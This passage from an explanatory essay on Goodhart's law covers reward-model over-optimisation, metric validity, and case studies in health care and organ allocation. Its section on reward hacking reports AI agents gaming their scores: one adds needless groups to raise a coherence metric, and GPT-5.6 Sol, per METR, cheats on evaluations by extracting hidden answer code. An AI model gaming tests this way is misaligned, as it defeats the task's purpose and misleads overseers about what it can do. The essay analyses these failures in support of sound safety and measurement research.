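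*Embedded Agency* suggests that this form of the problem is the easiest to overcome, by using Bayes' rule to correct for the noise. Here, that means halving every score. This makes the company's forecast unbiased, but it leaves the videos in the same order, so the company still chooses the same ones. The correction would improve the choice only if some scores were noisier than others, because the company could then discount the noisier ones more.

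Still, choosing by $M$ never does harm here. The average $G$ keeps rising as the company becomes more selective, and is always about 71% of what was possible. Gao and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the formula. If choosing by a metric makes things worse, either the noise has a different shape or something besides noise is contributing.

### Rare, very large errors

Suppose the metric for the same videos is now exact, except for a glitch that adds 100 points to one video in every thousand, at random. The top 10% by this metric have an average $G$ of 1.74, almost the best possible, and the top 1% average 2.43. But the top 0.1% are all glitched videos, and their average is 0, no better than a random choice. A company that tested the metric only on the top 10% would conclude that it worked very well and miss this failure.

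The glitch is a crude version of a heavy-tailed error. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows, that is, if $e^{tx} P(E > x) \to \infty$ for every $t > 0$. Normally distributed errors are light-tailed, so enormous ones practically never happen. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results for errors that are independent of the goal. If the error's tail is heavy enough, and heavier than the goal's, the average $G$ among items scoring above a threshold approaches the overall average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and $G$ has no upper limit, the average $G$ among those items rises without limit.

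A metric can fail to track its goal because a very high score can come from either quality or luck. If the metric's error is light-tailed, the top-scoring item is most likely very good and somewhat lucky, but if the error is heavy-tailed, the item is most likely ordinary and extremely lucky. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the tail is decisive. They call the law weak when further optimisation does nothing for the goal and strong when it harms the goal.

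Independence is a strong assumption, and weaker ones that sound sufficient can fail. Kwa and colleagues describe a metric whose errors average zero at every level of quality. Suppose it scores very good and very bad items exactly, but scores middling ones (those within one standard deviation of the average) with a lot of noise. Nearly all the highest scores then belong to middling items, because an excellent item never scores above its true value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formalises Goodhart's law without assuming independence.

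### Goods that the metric leaves out

A metric often entirely omits something that matters. Economists first studied this problem in employees. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled a worker who divides her effort among several tasks, some of which her employer can measure better than others.

Suppose a teacher has ten hours a week to prepare lessons. Her school wants her to spend five on exam topics and five on making pupils curious, but it can measure only exam results. On a flat salary she doesn't mind how she divides the hours, so she does as the school asks. Even a small bonus for exam results gives her a reason to spend all ten on exam topics. If pupils need both kinds of lesson, the school should pay no bonus, even though exam results are accurate and worth having.

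The conclusion depends on three assumptions: time spent on one task leaves less time for the other, the school has no usable measure of curiosity, and the teacher will do a decent week's work without a bonus. If she would otherwise do nothing, uneven effort may be better than none, and Boettger and Greer's defence of rewarding A is easier to accept.

An automated system has no professional pride to fall back on. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a designer who cares about several features of the world and a machine whose objective covers only some of them. A resource limit stops everything from rising at once. In their example, the designer of a recommender system cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of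 their squares can't exceed 100. The objective contains only the first two. The table follows a service that starts with a varied feed and a contented community. (The starting values are invented, and the system is assumed to trade away the two omitted goods evenly.)

| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
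| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimisation helps at first, because the service had been neglecting revenue and engagement. After the midpoint, the loss of diversity and well-being outweighs each gain in the objective. The objective rises throughout, so a team that watched only it would see steady progress.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general and much harsher version, in which optimising any fixed objective that omits something of value eventually pushes the total value below any given level. The proof assumes that the omitted good can fall far enough, that the tradeoffs become ruinous when the machine takes them to extremes, and that nobody ever changes the objective. In the table, the damage stops at 14.1 because pushing diversity or well-being below zero would free no more resources. How bad things get therefore depends on how far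 the neglected good can fall and how soon somebody intervenes.

### Over-optimising a reward model

The most careful measurements of how a metric diverges from its goal come from chatbots. Developers commonly ask people to choose between pairs of answers, then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices. They then tune the chatbot to score well on the reward model, which serves as a proxy for the people.

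Gao and colleagues at OpenAI studied what happens as the tuning continues. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train smaller proxy models. They then optimised answers against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning (adjusting the chatbot by trial and error) or by best-of-$n$ sampling (generating $n$ answers and keeping the one the proxy scores highest).

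At first the gold score rose along with the proxy score. Then it peaked and fell while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-$n$, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d).$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a statistical measure of how far the probabilities of different answers have moved from the original chatbot's. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers chose the formula after seeing results for $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more data gave better gold scores, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance.

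*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this rise and fall with a chatbot that gives a good answer 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% of the time and an odd one 2% of the time. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, because an irrelevant feature of the odd answer inflates its score. In ordinary output, reward and quality have a correlation of 0.88, which most engineers would be happy with. Choosing the best of 5 answers by reward raises average quality from 0.74 to 0.84, mainly by weeding out mediocre answers. With 100 answers, the odd one usually appears and is chosen, and average quality drops to 0.47. This is El-Mhamdi and Hoang's strong form of the law, since average quality is lower than it would be with no selection.

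Gao and colleagues used models from the GPT-3 family, which are long out of date, and their gold model was itself only a stand-in for people. Later work has found the same curve in other settings. Some newer methods train a chatbot directly on people's choices, with no separate reward model to exploit, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds over-optimisation there too, and Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fits it well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) addresses a gap in the original work, which varied the amount of preference data but did not find a formula for its effect. Such a formula would help developers estimate how much improvement a given set of human judgements can support.

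The odd answer also explains why a good test result is weak protection. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes an error that is small on the tested examples from one that stays small for every option the system could reach. The second would guarantee a limit on the loss. If $M$ were never more than 0.1 away from $G$, the option with the highest $M$ would be at most 0.2 below the best option on $G$. The gap would reach 0.2 if the metric overrated the chosen option by 0.1 and underrated the best one by 0.1. Tests on ordinary output can't establish such a limit, because optimisation selects for options that are rare in ordinary output.

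### Reward hacking in current agents

Reward hacking is scoring well on a metric in a way that defeats its purpose. An early case was a program that learned to get a high score in a boat-racing video game without finishing the course. Today's AI agents also do this on more serious tasks.

*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an agent that was improving a system for sorting items into a hierarchy of groups. The agent's score depended on how coherent the groups were. It found that making more groups raised the score, and it kept adding them until the deeper levels were full of single-item groups. The engineers limited the number of levels and added a guardrail metric, a second number meant to catch this kind of damage. Even then, none of 15 runs met all three of their usability criteria. The engineers concluded that the criteria conflicted and that more tuning wouldn't have helped.

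Sometimes hacking makes it hard to tell what a system can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

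The estimate depends on how METR counts those attempts. If they count as failures, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. If they count as successes, it is more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. If they are left out, it is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data.

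METR doesn't regard any of these three figures as robust. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting cheating as failure can understate its ability, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. METR instead used other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared, along with the long-term trend, to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

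### When people adopt the metric as their goal

In all these cases, somebody still wants the original goal and could in principle notice that the metric has drifted from it. *Value Capture* (2024), by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, describes how a metric can replace the goal in people's own thinking. People start with rich and partly unspoken values. An institution or an app then offers them a simplified version, usually a number, and they begin to reason with the number instead. Someone might buy a step counter to get healthier and end up walking on a sore knee to reach 10,000 steps. Someone else might join a social network to talk to people and come to care mainly about likes.

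Nguyen objects that a step count leaves out most of what is particular to one person's body and life, because it has to mean the same for everyone. Nguyen also objects that people who let the count define health for them stop adjusting their idea of health to their own circumstances, and in effect hand part of that job to whoever designed the counter.

In the terms of the earlier example, $M$ has not changed, but people have replaced $G$ with it. This can also happen inside an organisation, as when CarCorp's analyst stopped mentioning lead quality. It makes the problem harder to detect, because people whose values have changed this way may sincerely report that the system gives them what they want.

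But adopting a metric as a goal can be harmless or even helpful. A runner may enjoy chasing a faster time for a season and then drop it, and a step counter might get a sedentary person to care about exercise for the first time. Nguyen doesn't object to simple goals that people adopt temporarily and can drop. People's original values also aren't always worth protecting. How often metrics replace people's values, and for how long, is an empirical question that his argument leaves open.

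### Remedies and their limits

The remedies below are for a metric that no longer matches an acceptable goal. They don't justify a bad goal, such as selling needless repairs.

#### Weaker optimisation

Since the damage grows with optimisation pressure, an obvious response is to apply less of it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several works on limiting optimisation power, including a 2016 work by Jessica Taylor. She proposed the quantilizer, which picks at random from the top portion of ordinary behaviour rather than always choosing the best option. Applied to the top 10% of the three-answer chatbot's output, it would give the odd answer 20% of the time and the good one 80% of the time, for an average quality of 0.80, compared with 0.40 for always choosing the answer with the highest reward.

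Ordinary output in that example has a quality of 0.74, so the gain is modest. With a perfect metric, quality would have reached 0.90. The method also relies on ordinary behaviour being safe. At the 10% setting, an action can become up to ten times as common as before, so the method gives little protection if a single instance would be disastrous. Companies also have a commercial reason to resist the method, because a rival that optimises harder will report better numbers as long as everyone judges by the metric.

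It would be better to stop optimising when the true score peaks, but that requires some measurement of the true score. *Better Call Reward* (2026) proposes tracking the correlation between proxy and true reward over a moving window, and treats a drift towards zero as a warning. This signal can mislead, as in the video example, where the correlation fell from 0.71 to 0.25 while $G$ was still rising. The paper's other measure compares how much the two rewards have gained since the start, which is closer to what a developer needs to know.

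#### Penalties for departing from known behaviour

Many chatbot developers subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the KL divergence. They do this to keep the chatbot's output similar to the reward model's training data, where the reward model's errors are probably small.

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked much like stopping training early. It didn't improve the gold score for a given distance from the original chatbot, although they warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings. KL divergence also measures how much the probabilities have changed rather than how much the change matters, so a small, targeted change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little to the KL divergence.

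Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty for changing a model's behaviour can fail completely when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. For example, a chatbot might behave normally 999 times in 1,000 and on the remaining occasion produce an output that the reward model wrongly scores at 10,000. Its average reward would rise by about 10, but its overall behaviour would barely change. Such outputs aren't especially rare to begin with in a heavy-tailed distribution, so making them slightly more common adds almost nothing to the penalty.

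Kwa and colleagues' tests of two open reward models mostly suggested that the errors were light-tailed. But if the errors were light-tailed and independent of quality, over-optimisation shouldn't occur, and Gao and colleagues had observed it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and quality are related, so that features that wrongly raise the reward model's score also tend to make the answer worse. Capping the reward would remove the extreme scores, but some goals have real extremes. For example, a trading program with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid a huge loss.

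#### Revising the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem applies to an objective that never changes. They also show that a designer can keep making progress by regularly revising the objective to include the features that matter most at the time. In the recommender example, the designer would add diversity and well-being at about the midpoint. The guarantee of progress holds only if the machine changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up, sacrifices omitted goods only when doing so improves the objective, and leaves people free to change the objective. The designer must also notice when an omitted good has become important, which is difficult for something like community well-being that nobody knows how to measure well.

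Adding metrics is a milder form of the same remedy. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recommends using several metrics together with qualitative accounts. Several metrics are harder to game than one, but Manheim and Garrabrant note that they are subject to similar dynamics. A system that optimises a weighted sum of the metrics is still optimising a single metric.

#### Uncertainty about the objective

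*Why 'Explicit Uncertainty' Matters for the Future of Ethical Technology*, published by MIT Sloan Management Review in a section sponsored by Deloitte, makes a more ambitious proposal. It calls for algorithms that treat no objective as final and have explicit uncertainty instead of an intrinsic objective. A feed built this way might treat a long viewing session as evidence of either enjoyment or compulsion. That uncertainty would be a reason to ask the viewer, or to wait, instead of simply playing the next video as a feed that maximised minutes would.

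The system can reduce its uncertainty about the goal only by taking more measurements, and these can be flawed too. Viewers may answer questions carelessly, and their clicks were the flawed measure to begin with. Asking too often would also drive people away. The designers still decide which goals the system treats as possible. If they include only a preference for long videos and a preference for short ones, a viewer's answers can't show the system that she would rather be asleep.

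## How can one tell whether a metric is good enough?

Asking viewers what they want helps only if their answers measure it better than their clicks do, and that needs checking too. Psychologists and education researchers have worked on this problem for decades, because nobody can observe intelligence or teaching skill directly. They rely mainly on the idea of construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is meant to measure. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies this idea to automated decision systems. It treats validity as a matter of degree, to be argued for with several kinds of evidence.

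### Tests that a metric could fail

Before testing a metric, a team has to define the concept it is meant to measure. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025), a paper on evaluating generative AI, separates four levels: the broad idea with all its meanings, the definition the team settles on, the instrument that measures it, and the individual measurements. An "affordable" loan might be one the borrower repays in full, or one she repays without going short of food. Disagreement over which definition to use is about values, and better data won't settle it.

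Suppose the online lender chooses the second definition. Its metric is still whether the income on the application form covers the repayments. The table adapts Jacobs and Wallach's tests to this case.

| Test | Question | Check | Failing result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Does the score stay the same when nothing has changed? | Score the same applicants again a week later | Many switch between "affordable" and "unaffordable" |
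| Content validity | Does the metric cover the whole concept and nothing else? | Ask borrowers and debt advisers what makes a loan affordable | The metric omits rent and existing debts |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with a trusted measure of the same concept? | Have advisers go through 200 applicants' full finances | The advisers often disagree with the metric |
| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up something unrelated? | Show similar applicants different page wordings | The wording changes the score |
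| Predictive validity | Does it forecast related outcomes that it doesn't contain? | Follow borrowers and record missed rent | Those who passed easily miss rent as often as those who barely passed |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people act on it? | Compare applications and repayments before and after the lender adopts it | Applicants start overstating their incomes |

Metrics in public use have failed these tests. Many American school districts score teachers by changes in their pupils' test results. Jacobs and Wallach recount the case of Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Another teacher, Sarah Wysocki, received a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, her colleagues and her pupils' parents. In Britain, the Universal Credit benefits system could count wages paid on 30 March and 29 April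 as a single month's income, and so deny the claimant money. Its developers could have found the fault by moving the start of the month and checking whether the measured income changed.

A metric can also pass a test for the wrong reason. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Its scores would probably agree with those of other programs that rely on arrests, but all of these programs would miss crimes that led to no arrest. Accuracy on cases held back from training, the usual test of a predictive model, has the same weakness. It shows how well the model predicts arrests, but critics object to using arrests to measure reoffending.

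Consequential validity is the most debatable of these tests. Jacobs and Wallach follow the psychologist Samuel Messick in counting a measure's social effects as part of its validity. Some effects clearly should count, as when teachers drill pupils for the test and the scores stop reflecting good teaching. But if the repair firm accurately measured how easily homeowners get confused, the measure would do harm because it was accurate. Calling it invalid would confuse whether the metric is faithful to the goal with whether the goal is permissible.

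The same tests apply to AI systems. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns about trials that measure only the part of a task that AI makes easier, or in which AI raises scores by producing fluent or wordy text. Many developers now use one language model to grade another's answers. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses Jacobs and Wallach's framework to examine whether this practice is valid. Agreement between two such models is weak evidence that their grades are valid if both tend to give longer answers higher grades.

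### Medical cost in place of medical need

The best-known failure of this kind comes from American health care. Health systems run high-risk care management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra help from nurses and doctors. Because places are expensive, health systems use software to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) examined one widely used product. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million Americans a year.

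The programmes aim to help the patients who would benefit most. Health systems assumed these were the patients with the greatest needs, and the software estimated their needs by predicting their medical costs for the next year. It did not use race as an input.

The researchers had the software's inputs and scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, along with their later bills and medical records. When they compared the scores with later costs, they found little difference between Black and White patients with the same score. At the median score, for example, Black patients cost \$5,147 a year and White patients \$4,995. When they compared the scores with health, they found that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, above which the hospital's system selected patients automatically, Black patients had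 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia at the same score.

This happened because the hospital's Black patients cost \$1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Even a perfect forecast of costs would have underestimated Black patients' needs. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference in costs, including barriers to getting care, distrust of the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients.

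To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health in the year being predicted, which no forecast could have known, so it shows the size of the gap, not what a better model would achieve.

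To test the effect of changing the target variable, the researchers trained three new models in the same way and compared the top 3% of patients each model selected.

| Model trained to predict | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
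| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models differ only modestly on the usual measures of accuracy, and a developer could have defended any of them. But the choice of model nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients. The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients over White patients with the same score by 84%.

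Human review did not solve the problem. The hospital's system referred patients above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who could consider them for the programme. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health at each score.

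Whether predicted cost was an unfaithful metric depends on the goal. Obermeyer and colleagues note that the programmes exist partly to save money, and predicted cost is a more reasonable metric for that. A health system that cared only about savings would have to defend that goal to the sick patients it passed over. Even for saving money, avoidable cost would probably be a better target, because the programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies and increase some other costs. Need is also a proxy for benefit, since extra appointments may not help some very sick patients.

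### A five-year limit on the benefit of a liver

In Britain, a choice of target variable affected who received a liver. The National Liver Offering Scheme, which began in 2018, ranks adults on the waiting list whenever a liver becomes available from a donor who died of a brain injury. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* says the scheme aims to gain more years of life from each transplanted liver and reduce deaths on the waiting list. According to the British Liver Trust, the NHS considered giving livers to the sickest patients (need) or to those who would live longest afterwards (utility), but chose to give them to those who would gain the most extra life (benefit).

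The scheme measures benefit only over the next five years. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain the effect of this limit in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* The invented figures below illustrate it.

| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected years of life in the next five, without a transplant | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Expected years of life in the next five, with a transplant | 4.5 | 4.5 |
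| Gain that the score counts | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Expected remaining life without a transplant | 4 | 2 |
| Expected remaining life with a transplant | 35 | 14 |
| Gain over a lifetime | 31 | 12 |

The younger patient would gain more than twice as many years, but the liver goes to the older one. With a transplant, most groups of patients can expect to live about 4.5 of the next five years, so the score is close to 4.5 minus the years a patient would survive without one. Ranking by this score is nearly the same as ranking by need, so the five-year limit largely undid the developers' decision to rank by benefit instead.

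In 2015 a patient group in effect did a content-validity check and caught this, warning that a five-year limit would undercount the benefit to younger people. The developers had chosen five years because longer records weren't readily available. BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* later reported that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than those over 60.

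The model of survival without a transplant also wrongly predicted that patients with cancer would live longer than otherwise identical patients without it, and for about three years patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score. NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates in October 2022 but kept the five-year limit.

The scheme's defenders have evidence too. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports a simulation in which allocation by benefit led to fewer deaths on the waiting list than the system then in use. Narayanan and colleagues accept that the scheme saves more lives than its predecessor, but suspect this is because it measures need better and covers the whole country. Younger patients are also more likely to survive a longer wait, so giving them lower priority may prevent some deaths in the short term.

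The NHS has since reviewed the scheme. PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) asked for more weight on years of life beyond the limit. PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease that doctors often diagnose in patients' twenties or thirties. *NLOS*, the charity's September reply to a draft of the review, supports recommendations to stop using age as an unadjusted variable and to include quality of life in a score based on need. If the NHS adopts that score, it will change the scheme's goal as well as its metric.

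An allocation policy that took effect in October 2025 lists two changes, neither of them to the score. In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and would move to implementation. Patients have reason to watch that stage closely, because PSC Support says that some adjustments agreed earlier had gone unimplemented for more than five years.

### When improving the metric makes things worse

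Obermeyer and colleagues showed that cost was a poor guide to who was sick. Even a metric that is a good guide can mislead people who try to change it. Doctors use the term "surrogate endpoint" for a measurement that stands in for an outcome patients care about. Blood pressure, for example, can stand in for strokes, which take years to occur.

By the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Many prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats, hoping to prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs did so. Its researchers first gave the drugs to patients, then randomly assigned those whose extra beats had been suppressed to continue with a drug or take a placebo.

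In 1991, Echt and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, had more than doubled the death rate even though they improved the metric. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking one of the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%).

Extra heartbeats passed the predictive test, since they did forecast death. But they may have been mainly a sign of a damaged heart, and the drugs could cause dangerous rhythms of their own. In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice had proposed a stricter standard for a surrogate. If $Z$ is the treatment, $S$ the surrogate and $Y$ the outcome, the surrogate should satisfy

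$$P(Y \mid S, Z) = P(Y \mid S).$$

Once a doctor knows the surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient received should not improve the forecast of the outcome. This condition fails if the treatment affects the outcome in any way other than through the surrogate. Each drug may have its own side effects, so a surrogate that works for one drug may not work for another.

Online companies face the same problem when they compare two versions of a service, because they want to know the effect over months but usually have data from a week or two. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi et al., 2012) describes a bug that made Microsoft's search engine, Bing, return very poor results. Searches per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again and clicked on more advertisements. Either metric would have made the bug look like an improvement.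 Kohavi and colleagues preferred to count how often people came back to search.

The companies have an advantage over drug regulators because they run hundreds of experiments. They can check whether changes that improved the short-term metric also tended to improve the long-term one. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests at Netflix* (2023) compares forecasts from 14 days of data with results after 63 days. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time, although the forecasts missed at least a fifth of the changes that proved beneficial. This is a much better test than correlation, but it only shows how well one metric predicts another, not whether viewers were better off after 63 days.

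### The case against predictive optimisation

The four critics of the liver scheme make a broader argument in *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), which covers systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make decisions about that person based on the prediction. They argue that people should treat any such system as illegitimate unless its developer can show how it avoids a set of recurring flaws.

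One flaw is that the target variable can differ from the concept it is meant to measure, as cost differs from need. Another is that an accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision. For example, a judge who knows that a defendant is likely to miss a court date still doesn't know whether jail or a text-message reminder is the better response. The critics also argue that many events in people's lives are hard to predict, that the people a system meets often differ from those in its training data, and that its accuracy varies between groups. Finally, people find it hard to contest a system's decisions and have reasons to game it. In the 2024 journal version, Wang and colleagues conclude that these problems make predictive optimisation fail "on its own terms". If they are right, developers can't defend it as accurate, fair and efficient, even leaving wider moral concerns aside.

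Obermeyer and colleagues' results support the view that developers can fix a bad target variable. The manufacturer kept its existing data and training process and still removed most of the measured bias. But this deals with only one of the flaws, and finding that flaw took outside researchers with unusually good access.

An imperfect metric may still be good enough if the alternative is worse. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) simulated using an algorithm to decide which defendants in New York to release before trial, and estimated that it could cut missed court appearances by up to 25% without jailing more people than judges did. A commenter on the liver essay similarly argued that some rule is inevitable when organs are scarce, and that the rule the scheme replaced was also statistical.

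The critics partly allow for this. Narayanan and colleagues regard organ allocation as different from pretrial detention, partly because medical outcomes are easier to predict, and they don't oppose the liver algorithm in principle. All four also contributed to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), a working paper that proposes judging these systems as policy interventions, by their effects on people's outcomes.

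Putting the burden of proof on the developer seems right when an organisation could refrain from acting. A court, for example, doesn't have to jail anyone because of a forecast. The argument is weaker for donated livers, since somebody will receive each one and refusing to predict would only change how the NHS chooses the recipient. The developer should still have to show that its target variable is better than the available alternatives.

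### Testing again after optimisation

Optimisation can spoil a metric that once passed its tests, so a company has to repeat those tests on what the system selects. In the earlier example of a glitch that adds 100 points to one video in a thousand, an audit of 200 videos chosen at random would have an 18% chance of including a glitched video. In an audit of the top-scoring 0.1%, almost every video would be glitched.

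As with the child-welfare records, the help that people receive can distort the test. Narayanan and colleagues describe a model that predicted a lower risk of complications for pneumonia patients with asthma, because hospitals sent those patients to intensive care. Obermeyer and colleagues checked that the care programme's effect on patients' health was too small to explain their results. Where it is ethical, a company can guard against this distortion by leaving a small random group outside the system and measuring the same outcomes for people inside and outside it.

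It also helps to keep one measure of the goal that isn't used to train the system or set bonuses. The lender could have advisers examine a few hundred borrowers' finances each quarter, as long as staff don't use the advisers' verdicts to choose page designs.

### When the system changes what people want

These checks assume that the goal stays fixed while the metric drifts. But a system that influences people's preferences can change the standard by which they judge it. Suppose a man would rate a feed of local news 7 out of 10, both now and in six months. He would rate a feed of angry political clips 3 today, but after watching it for six months he would come to like it and rate it 9.

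After six months, he rates the angry feed 9 and the local news 7, but by his original tastes the local news would score 7 and the angry feed 3. Comparing his ratings with other evidence wouldn't reveal a problem, because his clicks, survey answers and subscription renewals would all reflect his new tastes. The metric might perfectly match what he wants at the time.

Always using his original tastes isn't a good solution either. People learn to enjoy difficult music, and a student may be grateful for a course she once dreaded. A system designed never to affect anyone's preferences could not teach people or introduce them to anything unfamiliar.

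Micah Carroll and colleagues study the problem formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). A reward function assigns a number to each outcome according to how much a person wants it. Standard methods treat this function as fixed, but the paper's model allows it to change over time and allows the AI system to influence the change. The researchers show that existing training methods can then reward a system for shifting people's preferences, even if nobody intended that. They compare eight definitions of serving the person and find that each either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious. They suggest there may be no straightforward solution.

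A company can at least find out whether its system is changing people. It could give a random group of users a feed that doesn't optimise for their reactions, and compare how their tastes develop with how other users' tastes do. It could also ask new users which changes in themselves they would welcome, and later show them how they have changed and ask whether they approve. Their approval would still be open to doubt, since the system may have influenced it too. Which influences are acceptable is a question about the goal, and the validity tests don't answer it.

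### Stakes and alternatives

No metric passes every test, so an organisation has to decide how much error it can accept. Sometimes it can compare the harm from the errors with the cost of reducing them. Of the 300 people who applied through the online lender's countdown page, 70 could not keep up with repayments, which cost each of them \$1,000. Suppose that checking bank records costs \$20 per applicant and would identify 30 of those 70. The checks would cost \$6,000 and save borrowers \$30,000, so the income on the form is not a good enough metric. If the loans were smaller and a failed one cost the borrower only \$50, the checks would save \$1,500, and the income on the form might be good enough.

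A total across everyone can hide a heavy loss to a few people, so a metric needs to be tested separately for each group it might harm. It also needs stronger evidence when its errors are hard to reverse, as with a missed transplant, than when a viewer can skip a bad video.

The comparison should include every realistic alternative, not just the previous system. The liver scheme looks good compared with the regional one it replaced, but less good compared with a version that counts more than five years of benefit. Better data may take years to collect, and the NHS has to allocate livers in the meantime. Using a flawed score is safer if somebody can correct individual mistakes. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis whose case the *Financial Times* investigated, learned by accident that the score existed. She found that her doctors could not override it and that she had no way to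 appeal. The draft review recommended an appeals process, and PSC Support wants the NHS to introduce one immediately.

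## May a feed be optimised for engagement?

A feed's errors matter because feeds choose posts for billions of people all day, even though a single bad video wastes only a few minutes, can be skipped, and does far less harm than a missed transplant. Most feeds rank posts by predicted engagement, which includes clicks, comments, minutes watched and other recorded use. Engagement carries information about what people value, but it also rises when readers are angry, can't stop, or stay only because all their friends are there, and a company can't distinguish these reasons by counting minutes.

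### How a feed scores a post

*Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* describes how many posts Twitter, now called X, has to choose from. About 42 million daily users write roughly 400 million posts a day, and each reads only a few hundred. The company's software removes clearly illegal material, picks candidate posts for each reader, and ranks them into a timeline with advertisements in between.

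"Keep people entertained" is too vague a goal to settle which of two posts comes first, so engineers use forecasts of what the reader will do. In a simple form,

$$\text{score} = w_1 P(\text{click}) + w_2 P(\text{comment}) + w_3 E[\text{minutes watched}].$$

Machine learning models estimate the two probabilities and the expected minutes, and people choose the weights. Real formulas have more terms. Twitter's ranking in April 2023 used predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including lingering on a post for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*).

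The weights can matter as much as the forecasts. Suppose a click counts 1 and a minute counts 0.5. (All the figures are invented.)

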